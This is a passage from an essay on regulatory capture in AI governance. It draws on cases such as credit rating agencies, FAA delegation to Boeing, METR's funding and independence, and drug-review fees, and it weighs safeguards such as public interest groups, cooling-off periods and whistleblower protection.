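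The consequences became much worse when the agencies rated securities built from home loans. A few banks brought most of the business and could take it to a rival agency. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis. The conflict of interest was one cause, and another was that the agencies' models assumed house prices would not fall nationwide at once. But an agency that might lose a client has little reason to look for faults in a model that produces the rating the client wants.

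In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign rating agencies to such securities, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law ordered only a study of the idea, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further and let a manufacturer's own staff do some of the checking. It has long relied on private engineers to certify parts of aircraft designs, because it could never employ enough of its own. Under a system that began in 2009, Boeing chose and managed the employees who acted on the agency's behalf. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

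While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing gave a piece of flight software more power to push the aircraft's nose down, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. The software helped cause two crashes after sensor failures, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. By then, Congress had required the FAA to approve the Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf and had forbidden managers to interfere with their work.

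Air travel became far safer during the decades in which the FAA delegated work, so delegation alone can't explain the crashes. Delegation became dangerous when the FAA lost track of what the manufacturer knew and the people doing the checks depended on the manufacturer for their careers. The Decoder reports that Amodei named the FAA as the model for testing AI before release. An AI regulator that copied the FAA would need enough experts of its own to notice when an auditor had missed something or had never received the relevant file.

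### Is METR independent?

METR examines both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its independence matters more than any other evaluator's. Sacks attacked it in September for being "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The columnist Erick Erickson made the case at greater length in Townhall, writing that the Survival and Flourishing Fund directs donations by Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic, and that non-profits with the same donors will advise any future AI regulator. He also pointed out that Anthropic chose METR.

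METR's account of its finances supports part of this. METR lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of money, but it also names many donors with no obvious stake in Anthropic, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. It earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months. With that much money from so many sources, it could probably keep operating without any one donor.

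METR has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from people who work at frontier developers. Its stated ban doesn't mention people who own shares in those companies, so Tallinn's money doesn't break the rule, but a stricter rule would exclude it. Erickson doesn't say how much METR received this way, and a small grant would matter less than a large one.

METR's staff also have ties to AI companies, though to more than one. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, a member of its technical staff, previously worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose former co-chief executive Holden Karnofsky is now at Anthropic. In a field this small, almost anyone able to examine frontier models will know people who build them. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

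METR also tries to show readers what its conclusions rest on. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it listed the unpublished material it had seen, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR has not exaggerated its role either. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, explained that it had only piloted informal evaluations and did not yet have formal arrangements with developers.

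The critics' argument also implies two opposing biases. If METR's donors want strict regulation, METR might exaggerate the dangers of AI, which would hurt Anthropic along with its competitors. If METR wants to protect Tallinn's investment, it would be expected to play down the dangers of Anthropic's models. It could do both by being gentle with Anthropic and harsh with competitors. A second evaluator with different donors could test for these biases by examining the same models and comparing its results with METR's.

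METR's record so far is encouraging but doesn't settle whether outside auditors can be independent. Its staff found new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, and in October they and a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit, found weaknesses in OpenAI's. But companies invite this kind of test in order to find weaknesses. METR would show its independence more clearly if it published a finding that delayed a profitable model and the company still let METR's staff work in its offices.

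METR doesn't rely on Anthropic for money, but it needs the company's permission to study it. It also uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it studies. AVERI, an auditing organisation led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, likewise refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts credits for using their models, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Brundage has suggested that the industry could pay for audits through a common pool, which would help auditors who live on fees. Auditors who depend on a company's invitation would still need a legal right of access.

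### Private regulators that compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, would give outside bodies a larger role. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments are too slow and know too little to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies should not regulate themselves. Their alternative works in four steps:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk.
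2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve those outcomes.
3. Every AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but may choose which one.
4. The government supervises the regulators and can take away their licences.

Competition would reward private regulators for inventing cheaper and better ways to check AI, and the fees they charge could pay for experts whom a government can't afford. Hadfield and Clark expect licensing to keep these regulators from competing on leniency, because a regulator that let its clients miss the government's targets would lose its licence.

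One objection is that clients will look for leniency anyway. If a strict regulator would delay a product at a cost of $30 million and a lenient one would miss the problem, avoiding the delay gives the client a much stronger reason to switch than any difference in fees. American banking has a precedent. The Office of Thrift Supervision, one of the two federal agencies that overrode state mortgage laws, relied on fees from the lenders it supervised. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to it from another federal regulator. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office.

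Hadfield and Clark's safeguard works best for frequent harms, because the government can count them, and is weak against rare disasters. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 1 percent chance. After ten years, the lenient regulator would still have about a 90 percent chance of a clean record (0.99¹⁰). The government could detect the difference only by inspecting the regulators' work. That takes some of the expertise the plan was meant to make unnecessary, though less than regulating the companies directly, because a small staff could recheck a sample of cases.

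Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled a market for private AI regulators in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). In their model, paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour works badly, because companies learn how closely the regulator looks and adjust, leaving it little reason to improve. They recommend that governments pay regulators by default and withhold payment when they miss something they should have caught. Somebody would still have to find what the regulator missed.

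SB 813 similarly has the state approve private bodies and lets clients choose among them, but it doesn't require anyone to use them. California's agency must also decide by January 2028 how to suspend or remove an auditor that fails to follow appropriate standards. If the agency waits for complaints, it may seldom hear about a lenient auditor, because the client has no reason to complain and the public won't have seen the report.

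## Which safeguards make capture harder?

An audit report does little good if the agency that receives it won't act. Legislators can make action more likely by changing who sits in on the agency's decisions, how many agencies can enforce a rule, who pays their staff and where those staff may work next. AI rules may be too weak, they may shut out the largest companies' rivals, or officials may abuse them. But a safeguard against one of these dangers can make another worse.

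### A seat for public interest groups

Inspectors who deal with the same company for years learn when to trust it, which saves both sides time, but they also have more reason to go easy on it. To prevent this, governments can rotate inspectors, limit their discretion, or have one agency oversee several industries. In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) argue that these remedies also make useful cooperation harder. They propose adding a public interest group, such as a trade union or a consumer association, as a third party. It would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on its negotiations with the company, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

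They analyse regulation as a game in which the company can comply in good faith or evade the rules, and the agency can be flexible or harsh. The following payoffs are illustrative:

| | Agency is flexible | Agency is harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | Company 4, agency 4 | Company 0, agency 5 |
| Company evades | Company 5, agency 0 | Company 2, agency 2 |

Let *w* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that the agency gives to the company's payoff instead of its own. The agency's gain from being harsh is then:

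- against a company that complies, *w*(0 − 4) + (1 − *w*)(5 − 4) = 1 − 5*w*
- against a company that evades, *w*(2 − 5) + (1 − *w*)(2 − 0) = 2 − 5*w*

An agency that gives no weight to the company's interests (*w* = 0) is harsh whether the company complies or evades. If *w* is between 0.2 and 0.4, the agency is flexible with companies that comply but still punishes those that evade, which gives the best combined result. If *w* is above 0.4, it lets evaders off. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore conclude that some capture is desirable, though by Carpenter and Moss's definition an agency that serves the public better has not been captured. The public interest group matters most when *w* is too high, because if the group can sue when the agency won't, the company gains little from winning the agency over.

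Ayres and Braithwaite call their case purely theoretical, but workplace safety offers some evidence for it. American law lets workers' representatives accompany safety inspectors, and the economist David Weil found in 1991 that unionized workplaces had more inspections and paid higher penalties. But unions have members on the factory floor, and few AI campaign groups have anyone inside a frontier developer. These groups would need access to unredacted audit reports, which even Illinois officials have no explicit right to see. They would also need a right to sue, because only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties. Sharing the reports with more people would make a leak of dangerous details more likely.

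Someone also has to choose the group. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss letting political parties name their preferred groups before an election, or giving every citizen a voucher to assign to one. They expect the groups left out to keep watch on the one chosen. One of the two writers had worked for an Australian federation of consumer groups that had the resources to sit on only about 50 standards committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for the drafts and minutes. The federation trusted the standards body to warn it of problems, because the body knew the federation would probably find out anyway and cause trouble.

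*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their work, argues that they underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence. The objection is serious for AI because corporate donations have led non-profits to echo their donors' comments on federal rules, and some of Anthropic's investors fund AI safety groups. A law could exclude groups that take money from developers or their large shareholders, but this would leave fewer groups with enough expertise.

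A right to sue is also of little use if the penalty is too small. *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of Ayres and Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, recommends a ladder of penalties that starts with persuasion and ends with closing the business. If an agency can only issue a warning or impose a ban, companies will expect that it will never use the ban for an ordinary offence. A study of 96 Australian agencies found that one group of agencies had enormous powers, such as revoking licences, but hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite think such powers make gentle persuasion work, but the study could not show whether these agencies achieved more than others.

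### Several regulators

Suppose a company would gain $50 million if nobody enforced a rule against it, and winning over an agency costs $20 million. If one agency enforces the rule, the company comes out $30 million ahead by winning it over. If any of three agencies can enforce the rule on its own, the company has to win over all three, which costs $60 million, more than it would gain. But if all three must agree before anyone can punish the company, it only has to win over one, which again costs $20 million.

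The effect reverses when an incumbent wants to keep out a new competitor. If the newcomer needs approval from all three agencies, the incumbent has to win over only one to block it. If approval from any one is enough, the incumbent must win over all three. But a reckless developer can then look for the most lenient agency, as Countrywide did among banking regulators.

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) gives another reason to divide the work. In its model, splitting tasks and means of monitoring among self-interested regulators leaves each with less discretion to make wasteful deals with the company. *The Regulation of Interdependent Markets* describes an earlier model by Martimort in which two self-interested regulators of the same company may serve the public better than one. Both results come from mathematical models in which the regulators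 act separately. Real regulators, like state legislatures, may act together, and the company could then win over three agencies with little more effort than it would need for one.

American tobacco litigation shows that having several enforcers can make capture harder, but also that companies can turn this arrangement to their advantage. Mississippi sued the cigarette makers in 1994, five years before the federal government did, and other states followed. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states at least $206 billion over 25 years. But the payments depended partly on how many cigarettes those companies sold, which gave the states a financial interest in their sales. The settlement also encouraged states to make smaller manufacturers that hadn't joined pay into escrow accounts, which protected the large companies' market share.

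Having more enforcers also means that more officials can harass a company. A president or governor who wants to punish a developer can do so more easily with several agencies to choose from, particularly if they all report to the same person.

### Separating promotion from regulation

When Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, it gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited the old agency's regulatory staff. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still affected how the new agency regulated it, even though promotion was no longer one of the agency's legal duties.

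Later critics had the opposite complaint, that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was too slow to approve reactors. It issued no permit to build a new power reactor between 1978 and 2012. High costs and weak demand explain much of this gap, since few companies wanted to build. But an agency responsible only for safety also had little reason to hurry. In 2024 Congress told the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

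The Minerals Management Service had an even more obvious conflict of interest. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them, and inspected their rigs. Government investigators found that some of its staff had accepted gifts from the industry. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers in April 2010, the Interior Department divided the agency's work among three new bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. In 2016 Congress's Government Accountability Office found that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight.

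Separation therefore seems necessary but far from sufficient. For AI, it would mean taking responsibility for safety away from bodies such as the Super Intelligence Force, whose first task is to keep America ahead. The government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. Mehta (2026) observes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that the government turned the centre toward standards and innovation in 2025, and thinks this would hinder any duty to report safety problems. Moving the centre to a new agency would help only if the agency's head did not answer to the commerce secretary.

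### Who pays the regulator?

A regulator that depends on yearly budget votes can lose its funding after it offends a powerful industry. Congress tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from this by funding it through the Federal Reserve, but in 2025 Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau could receive. Funding an agency outside the yearly budget process makes its money harder to cut, though a determined legislature can still do so.

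The US Food and Drug Administration has charged the drug industry fees for reviewing new medicines since 1992, and in return has promised to meet deadlines. These fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of its work on human drugs. Review times fell from more than two years to about one.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were more than five times as high for drugs the agency approved just before a deadline as for those it approved at other times. The estimate is very uncertain because companies withdraw few drugs, and agency staff disputed some of the data. However, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approval had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew had caused the loss of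 at most 56,000.

The fees and the deadlines were introduced together, so neither study shows that industry money made reviewers lenient. The process for renewing the fees creates a clearer opportunity for capture. Every five years, the agency negotiates its goals with the companies, and it badly needs a deal because it could have to dismiss reviewers if Congress did not renew the fees in time.

A compulsory levy would be a safer way to fund an AI regulator. If frontier developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $100 million a year. Legislators could fix the formula in law, so that companies couldn't negotiate it or switch to another regulator. But a levy tied to the industry's revenue also gives the regulator a reason to want the industry to grow. It would be better to set the agency's budget first and then divide the bill among developers by size,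 with small ones exempt. Even then, companies will lobby whoever sets the budget.

### Experts inside government

A regulator with its own experts can check a company's claims. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025 and has advertised posts paying up to about £145,000. That is unusually high for the British civil service but much less than senior researchers can earn at frontier developers. Some of the institute's early leaders came from those developers, including Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

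Even good staff need access to a model to test it. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had not given the institute access to their models before release, although they had agreed at a summit the previous November to allow government testing. Access improved later that year, when the institute tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In May 2024 the institute published results for five models and reported that users could easily get around the safeguards of all of them, but it did not name the models, so customers could not use the results to choose between them.

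The institute can make independent scientific judgements under these conditions, but it cannot choose what to examine. The AI Now Institute points out that the British and American institutes developed some of their testing standards with companies such as Scale AI, which sells services to AI developers. The American institute chose Scale AI as an outside evaluator in February 2025, and Meta bought 49 percent of the company four months later.

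Companies can also influence public expertise by paying for it. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that some government posts have no public funding or rely on outside money, and that companies can pay for them. Another, a former congressional staffer, said that technical advisers make legislators less likely to adopt the most extreme forms of regulation. If the industry pays those advisers' salaries, nobody can be sure that they are only preventing unworkable laws. Wei and colleagues recommend public money for technical staff and for shared computing that researchers could use without a company's help.

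Regulators can also limit their reliance on a company's own figures. Mehta gives an example from banking, where large banks may use their own models to calculate how risky their loans are, and must hold more capital for riskier loans. Many banks chose favourable assumptions, so international regulators ruled that a bank's own total for risky assets can't go below 72.5 percent of the total under a standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. Mehta proposes that AI developers publish their own risk scores beside standard ones, so that outsiders could see large differences. This would need a standard measure of AI risk that experts trust, which does not yet exist.

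### Limits on the revolving door

A cooling-off period bars officials from working in the industry for some time after they leave government, which makes the job offers that De Chiara and Schwarz describe less valuable. But the offers may still be tempting. If an official could earn an extra $300,000 a year for ten years, a two-year ban would reduce the total from $3 million to $2.4 million.

In the United States, most senior federal officials may not lobby their former agency for a year after leaving, but they may immediately join a company and advise its lobbyists. The restriction applies only above a certain salary. In *Closing the Revolving Door* (2022), Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found unusually many federal salaries just below that level, particularly in agencies with broad regulatory powers. Some officials apparently gave up pay to avoid the restriction, which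 suggests that it matters to them.

A long ban on officials joining AI companies after they leave government might deter good researchers from entering government, because two years away from AI research can make someone's knowledge obsolete. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible experts work outside the industry and would stay out of it after leaving government. The government could pay former officials during the ban, or let them work at universities and non-profits. It could also apply the longest bans only to people who decide individual cases, such as whether a company may release a model.

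These rules also have to be enforced, and according to another interviewee, government ethics offices review conflicts of interest less rigorously in AI than in older industries because they don't understand the companies or the jobs. Wei and colleagues suggest giving those offices more money and specialist training. Neither would stop the White House from granting waivers to its own advisers, as it did for David Sacks.

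### Publishing meetings and drafts

Since 2014, European commissioners and the most senior Commission officials have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. Researchers have used these records to calculate the industry's share of meetings on AI. The records list the subject of a meeting but seldom show what anyone asked for, and a company can keep its name out of them by sending a trade association or talking to officials at a dinner instead.

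Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that transparency was enough, and one thought that publishing lobbyists' meetings would be slightly effective. Another recalled dinners that pushed the limits on gifts as far as possible. But a third thought that US laws requiring lobbyists and foreign agents to register worked because officials enforced them strictly.

Records of who proposed changes to a bill are often more useful than officials' meeting diaries. A legislature could require each amendment to name the people who proposed it and attach any wording they supplied. If California had done this in September 2025, the public would know who asked for the audits to be removed from SB 53. The rule would cost little, but legislators may find it harder to compromise when every concession is public. Lobbyists could also suggest changes by phone and let a legislator's staff write them down.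 A penalty for leaving out a name would discourage this, although the omission would be hard to prove.

Early publication matters too. Wei and colleagues recommend giving consumer and civic groups access before anyone has written a bill, but warn that wider consultation takes time while AI changes quickly.

### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees may know about a hidden test result long before a regulator does. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 percent of the frauds, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent. Most of the employees who gave their names said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed.

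Financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where a company that overcharges the government can be sued under the False Claims Act and the whistleblower receives part of the money the government recovers. Elsewhere they exposed only 14 percent. Ayres and Braithwaite trace such private prosecutions back to medieval England and note that Congress revived them in the 1980s, mostly affecting defence contractors. Both employees and public interest groups can bring them.

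AI employees who speak out can have a great deal to lose. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the condition after the report. California's SB 53 now bars large frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but it doesn't protect contractors. Rewarding whistleblowers with a share of the law's fines would not change much, because a fifth of the maximum $1 million fine is $200,000, while an early employee's shares may be worth millions.

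Whistleblowers can be mistaken or motivated by an unrelated grievance, and a careless report could reveal how to misuse a model. A secure office with technical staff could check reports before acting on them. That office could also be captured, and an official there might warn the company, so employees should have a choice of at least two places to report. Whistleblower protections should also cover civil servants, who are the most likely to see a minister misuse a licensing power.

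### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence and recommend a policy. Companies can't cultivate the assembly's members years in advance, because nobody knows who they will be, and the members have no election campaigns to fund. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens considered abortion, a subject politicians had avoided for decades, and recommended allowing it in much wider circumstances than the law did. In a referendum the next year, 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban.

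A French citizens' assembly on climate policy had less influence. President Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but his government weakened or rejected many of them after the assembly finished in 2020. Lobbyists could still approach ministers, even if they had no access to the assembly's members.

A citizens' assembly would suit questions about values better than technical ones. It could recommend how much risk of a disaster people should accept in return for better medicines, but it could not check a developer's test results. Its weak point is the choice of witnesses and briefing papers. If frontier developers supplied most of them, the citizens might come to share the companies' outlook within a few weekends. An organising committee with members from opposing sides would reduce this risk.

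### Review and expiry dates

Mehta recommends expiry dates for laws as a protection against officials. If a law expires unless the legislature renews it, a government that inherits a reporting system or a licensing power has to justify keeping it.

Expiry dates also help anyone who wants no rules. In the US Senate, opponents of a permanent law usually need 60 votes to repeal it, but 41 senators can end an expiring law by blocking its renewal. If a law lasts five years and each renewal has an 80 percent chance of passing, the law has about a 51 percent chance of surviving the three renewals it needs to last twenty years (0.8³). Each renewal also gives lobbyists another chance to ask for changes, and the drug industry gets this chance every five years.

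Legislators could therefore put expiry dates on officials' powers but not on companies' duties. A power to block a model on grounds of national security could end after five years, while the duty to report incidents continued. Review dates would be safer for duties. An independent body would have to report on whether a rule worked, and the rule would stay in force until legislators changed it. However, nobody would be forced to vote on a reporting duty, even if it was outdated or helped incumbents.

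### Which safeguard for which danger?

| Safeguard | Rules too weak | Rules that shut out rivals | Abuse by officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interest groups that can sue | Helps | Helps only if a group speaks for customers or newcomers | Helps a little |
| Several agencies, any of which can enforce | Helps | May raise small companies' costs | May make it worse |
| Separate promotion and regulation | Helps | May make regulators too cautious | Little effect |
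| A compulsory levy | Helps | Little effect if small companies are exempt | May make officials harder to control |
| Government experts | Helps | Helps to identify useless requirements | Little effect |
| Cooling-off periods | Helps | Helps | Little effect |
| Published meetings and drafts | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Whistleblower protection | Helps | Little effect | Helps if it covers civil servants |
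| Citizens' assemblies | Helps with broad goals | Helps a little | Helps a little |
| Expiry dates | Makes it worse | Helps | Helps |

These judgements rest more on reasoning than on measurement, because nobody has tested most of these safeguards on an AI regulator. Most of the safeguards mainly address weak rules. For the other dangers, Mehta suggests free compliance tools and grants for small developers, and a law that forbids officials to use safety reports for any purpose other than safety. Officials should also collect as little information as possible, because a regulator cannot give an intelligence agency a company's customer data if it never received that data.

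People who study capture disagree about how far to keep companies away from regulators. Drawing on campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries, Birhane and colleagues call for separating public and private interests and for binding rules on contacts between government and industry. They rely on journalists, lawsuits and public pressure to win these safeguards. Wei and colleagues also want stricter ethics rules, but they consider industry's participation inevitable and often useful. The tobacco comparison supports Birhane and colleagues' position when a company wants to influence a rule's goal. It is less helpful for technical details, because a government can restrict cigarettes without much help from cigarette makers but can't yet test a frontier model properly without its developer.

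Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, is more worried about the safety rules, arguing that powerful organisations could use them to enrich themselves unjustly. Metcalf also criticises several remedies that others have proposed. This argument conflicts with any plan that treats more regulation as the answer to corporate influence. An agency with more money, staff and powers is better able to resist a company, but is also more valuable to capture.

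Strict conflict-of-interest rules create a similar difficulty. If 200 people in a country could competently examine a frontier model, and 150 of them had recently worked for a developer or owned shares in one, banning everyone with such ties would leave 50. Some of those 50 might strongly oppose the industry or have too little practical experience. A government could instead require new staff to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their former employer. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an official who stays out of every decision about OpenAI will miss much of the agency's work.
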